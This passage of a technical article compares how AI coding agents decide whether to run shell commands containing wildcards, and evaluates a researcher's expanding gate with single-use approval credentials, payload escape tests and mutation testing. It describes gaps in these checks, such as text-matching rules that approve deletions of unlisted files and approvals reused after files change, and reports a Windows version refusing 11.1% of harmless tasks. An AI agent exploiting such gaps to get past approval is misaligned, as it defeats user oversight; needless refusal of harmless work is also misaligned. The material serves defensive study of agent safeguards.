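| `rm old/draft.tmp` | matches | doesn't match | matches |
| `rm *.tmp` | matches | matches | matches |

In the last row, the star in the rule matches the star in the proposed command as it would any other character. The rule applies to the command's text, so it allows the command however many files the shell then finds. All three kinds of star can also match a space, so a rule that seems to cover one file name can cover several.

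### Other agents

The documentation of other agents says less about wildcards in a proposed command, but it does explain what their checks examine.

Google's *Policy engine* describes Gemini CLI's rules for shell commands, which match commands by their opening text or with a regular expression. The document mentions wildcards only for tool names. By default, Gemini CLI asks the user before running a shell command, and it asks when a command contains a redirection even if a rule allows the command.

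Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* covers agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Common read-only commands run automatically, while `rm` needs approval unless the user changes the setting. Approving a command prefix also approves other arguments after it, so the approval does not limit what a wildcard there matches. Microsoft warns that its detection of file writes is limited and that it parses zsh and fish commands with a Bash grammar. Those shells handle unmatched patterns differently from Bash, as the earlier comparison showed. The page describes automatic approval as a convenience, not a security boundary.

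Copilot CLI restricts which directories a command can reach. GitHub says it checks a shell command by splitting the text into tokens and picking out those that look like paths, and warns that this detection has limitations. The text of `rm *.tmp` doesn't name any files, so it contains no file names to pick out.

The table reports what each agent's documentation said. Most of these pages are undated, so all the dates except Junie's are those of stored copies, and the makers may have changed the agents' behaviour since then.

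| Agent | Documentation as of | What decides about `rm *.tmp` |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3 June 2026 | the sandbox, or rules applied to the whole shell invocation |
| Gemini CLI | 14 August 2026 | a rule on the command's text, otherwise the user |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | 31 October 2026 | a rule on the command's text, otherwise the user |
| Visual Studio Code | 18 November 2026 | a rule on each command's text, otherwise the user |
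| Junie | 30 November 2026 | a rule on each command's text, otherwise the user |
| Copilot CLI | undated | tool permissions, and paths guessed from the text |
| OpenCode | undated | a rule on the command's text, otherwise the user |

### A gate that expands wildcards

Jing's study of October 2026 takes the other approach. A separate component, the realiser, has `bash -c` expand the command, then builds a structured record from the result. The record includes the program's name, its operands, the place each path resolves to and the number of targets that expansion added. The gate uses this record, without reading any shell syntax, to decide whether to allow the command, deny it or ask a person.

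The realiser marks commands it can't work out in advance, such as pipelines and command substitutions, as undecidable, much like the "cannot tell" result recommended earlier. For other commands, the gate follows symbolic links and bases its decision on each file's real location. It treats some directories as a working area and others as protected.

The expansion count records how many targets a wildcard added, not whether the command contained one, so if `*.tmp` matches only `build.tmp`, the gate treats `rm *.tmp` and `rm build.tmp` alike. This makes sense for judging the command's effect, but whoever wrote `rm *.tmp` may not have known that `build.tmp` existed.

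The gate usually doesn't need the expansion count, because it also counts the paths in a command. Jing found one exception, the case noted earlier of a `cp` or `mv` whose wildcard expands to exactly two names. The expanded command, such as `cp app.log app.log.1`, looks like an ordinary copy, and only the expansion count shows that a wildcard supplied the names.

The realiser also mishandled commands that Bash couldn't parse. It lost the error status and continued with an empty argument list, so the gate had no target to check and no reason to deny the command. Jing fixed this by making a failed parse return an error, which leads to a refusal. Over the series of changes that included this fix, wrong permissions in one set of test commands fell from 42 to 30.

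The same kind of failure later appeared elsewhere, after Jing relaxed a rule that required human review of every command without a path. The gate then allowed a recursive deletion because the realiser had failed to extract its target. An added safeguard sent the command back for review.

### An approval that works once

When the gate's system approves a command, it issues a credential that the executor must check before running anything. The credential covers the program, the full argument list, the paths, the files' device and inode numbers, and a hash of their contents. It works only once, and it fails if log rotation has put a different file at `app.log.1`, because the inode number no longer matches.

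*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) explains how the credential took this form. The paper tested an earlier Windows version of the system on 313 cases. At first the system checked only a hash of what the agent had declared it would do, so a file that changed after approval still ran. It also allowed an approval to be used more than once, and blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts in tests. Once approvals were single-use, it blocked every reuse attempt.

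The system reads its whole record of credentials each time it checks one, so checks get slower as credentials accumulate. With 10,000 credentials on file, Jing measured about 19 milliseconds per check, or 38 if the system also reads a second record. With 100,000, checks took 218 and 440 milliseconds. Jing proposes keeping the record in memory, which should remove most of the delay.

### What did the tests find?

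The gate gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table, which was run once with the agent declaring in advance which files it would act on and once without. Jing also adapted 216 commands from the Windows study, and the gate allowed 30 that it should have denied according to the original cases. Jing attributes 20 of these to faults in the translation or to attacks that the translated command no longer contained. The other 10 were allowed because the Windows version protected some files by name, while the Linux version protects them by location.

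In a further test, Jing ran 65 small scripts, or payloads, to measure what happened on the machine. The gate was expected to stop 57 of them and let 8 through. An escape is a payload that should have been stopped but visibly changed the test files.

| | No gate | Gate stops "deny" | Gate stops "deny" and "ask" | Same, with wrapper text removed | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
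| Other payloads meant to be stopped | 32 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 49 |
| Harmless payloads that ran | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the gate on, none of the 25 escapes occurred. The other 32 harmful payloads caused no visible change even without the gate, so they show little about its benefit. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access, allowed 8 escapes when Jing gave it the same policy.

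The third column shows what happened when the test also blocked every command for which the gate returned "ask": none of the harmless payloads ran. The gate returned "ask" 532 times, never in response to a real action. Comment lines and the standard text that Jing's generator had put around each payload triggered all of these answers. After Jing removed that text, the stricter setting blocked nothing harmless.

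Eight harmless payloads are also too few to show that the gate rarely refuses harmless work. The Windows version refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, according to Jing. A gate with that refusal rate would still let all eight payloads through 39% of the time (0.889⁸ ≈ 0.39).

All these results are for the gate as a whole and don't isolate its handling of wildcards. The payload test also doesn't show that the gate closes the window between checking a command and running it. The gate judged the text of each payload before the script ran, so the script's own shell would have expanded any wildcard again.

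### Why deleting a file raised the mutation score

A perfect result on 61 cases could mean that the gate is good or that the cases are too easy. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two. The tester puts a small deliberate error in the program and reruns the tests. If a test result changes, the tests have "killed" that faulty version, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, so it measures how well the tests detect errors, not how often the program is right.

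Jing made 50 mutants of the gate, and the tests killed 46, a score of 92.0%. Three of the four survivors revealed gaps in the tests. The tests killed the fourth when one decoy file was missing from the test directory, which raised the score to 94.0% with no change to the gate, the mutants or the text of the test commands.

The mutant ignored the expansion count and relied on the number of paths. Whether that error changes a decision depends on how many names a wildcard matches. The `cp` and `mv` exception suggests how one file could change the result. If a pattern after `cp` matches three names, the number of paths is enough to trigger a review, and the mutant returns the same result as the real gate. If one of those files disappears, only the expansion count triggers the review, so the mutant returns a different result and a test catches the error.

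So the higher score doesn't mean that the gate or its tests had improved. The result of any check that expands wildcards depends on which files are present, so a test of one is repeatable only if the tester restores the same files first. Jing learned this by comparing a new score with an old one from a different directory state. The two scores differed by two points for reasons unrelated to the code.

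In another run, the score fell from a perfect 61 out of 61 to 59 because the gate wrongly allowed two commands. A bind mount makes the same files appear under a second path. An earlier test had left the directory without one, and the gate no longer detected that the two paths led to the same place. After Jing restored the directory, the score returned to 61.

### How far can these results be trusted?

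Jing worked alone and wrote the rules, the test cases and the mutants, so all three may share a blind spot, as Jing acknowledges in the paper. The test sets are small and handmade. Jing has submitted the work to the IEEE, but it hasn't yet been peer reviewed. In its favour, the paper reports five predictions that were wrong, along with the bugs they exposed.

The gate's most important limit for wildcards is that it checks each statement in a sequence without accounting for the effects of the ones before it. In the earlier example, `tar xf data.tar; rm *.tmp`, it would miss any `.tmp` files that `tar` unpacks and `rm` then deletes. The gate also checks only files, not what a command sends over a network.

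### How do the approaches compare?

| | When it prompts | Files it can miss | What it can show the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | when a command has to leave the sandbox and no rule allows the whole script | all matches, since it lists none | the command's text |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | for a wildcard, unless the program's flags are all read-only or a rule matches the text | all matches, since it lists none | the command's text and a short description |
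| Jing's gate | when the expanded command has several targets | files that an earlier statement creates or that appear after the check | the resolved targets and the reason for the decision |

The difference is clearest in the earlier example where `rm *.tmp` matches one file on its first run and forty on its second. If no saved rule covers the command, Claude Code shows the same prompt both times. Jing's gate would treat the first run as deleting a single file, which it can allow if the file is in the working area, and would send the second run to a person. This avoids a prompt when the risk is low, but the number of files is only a rough guide to the risk.

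For commands that only read, Claude Code's approach works better than expanding the pattern. It allows `wc -l *.txt` without checking any file names, and that decision stays correct if the directory changes. A gate that expands the pattern does more work and could prompt the user about a long list of files that `wc` can't harm.

No figures are available on how many prompts each approach would cause for wildcards alone. The counts from the YoloFS experiments cover many kinds of file tasks, and Jing's payloads were used to measure blocking, not how often a real user would have to answer a prompt.

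An approver who sees only `rm *.tmp` has to list the matches separately, possibly under different settings, to find out what the command will delete. Jing's gate has already worked out the targets to make its decision, so software built on it could name them in the approval prompt.
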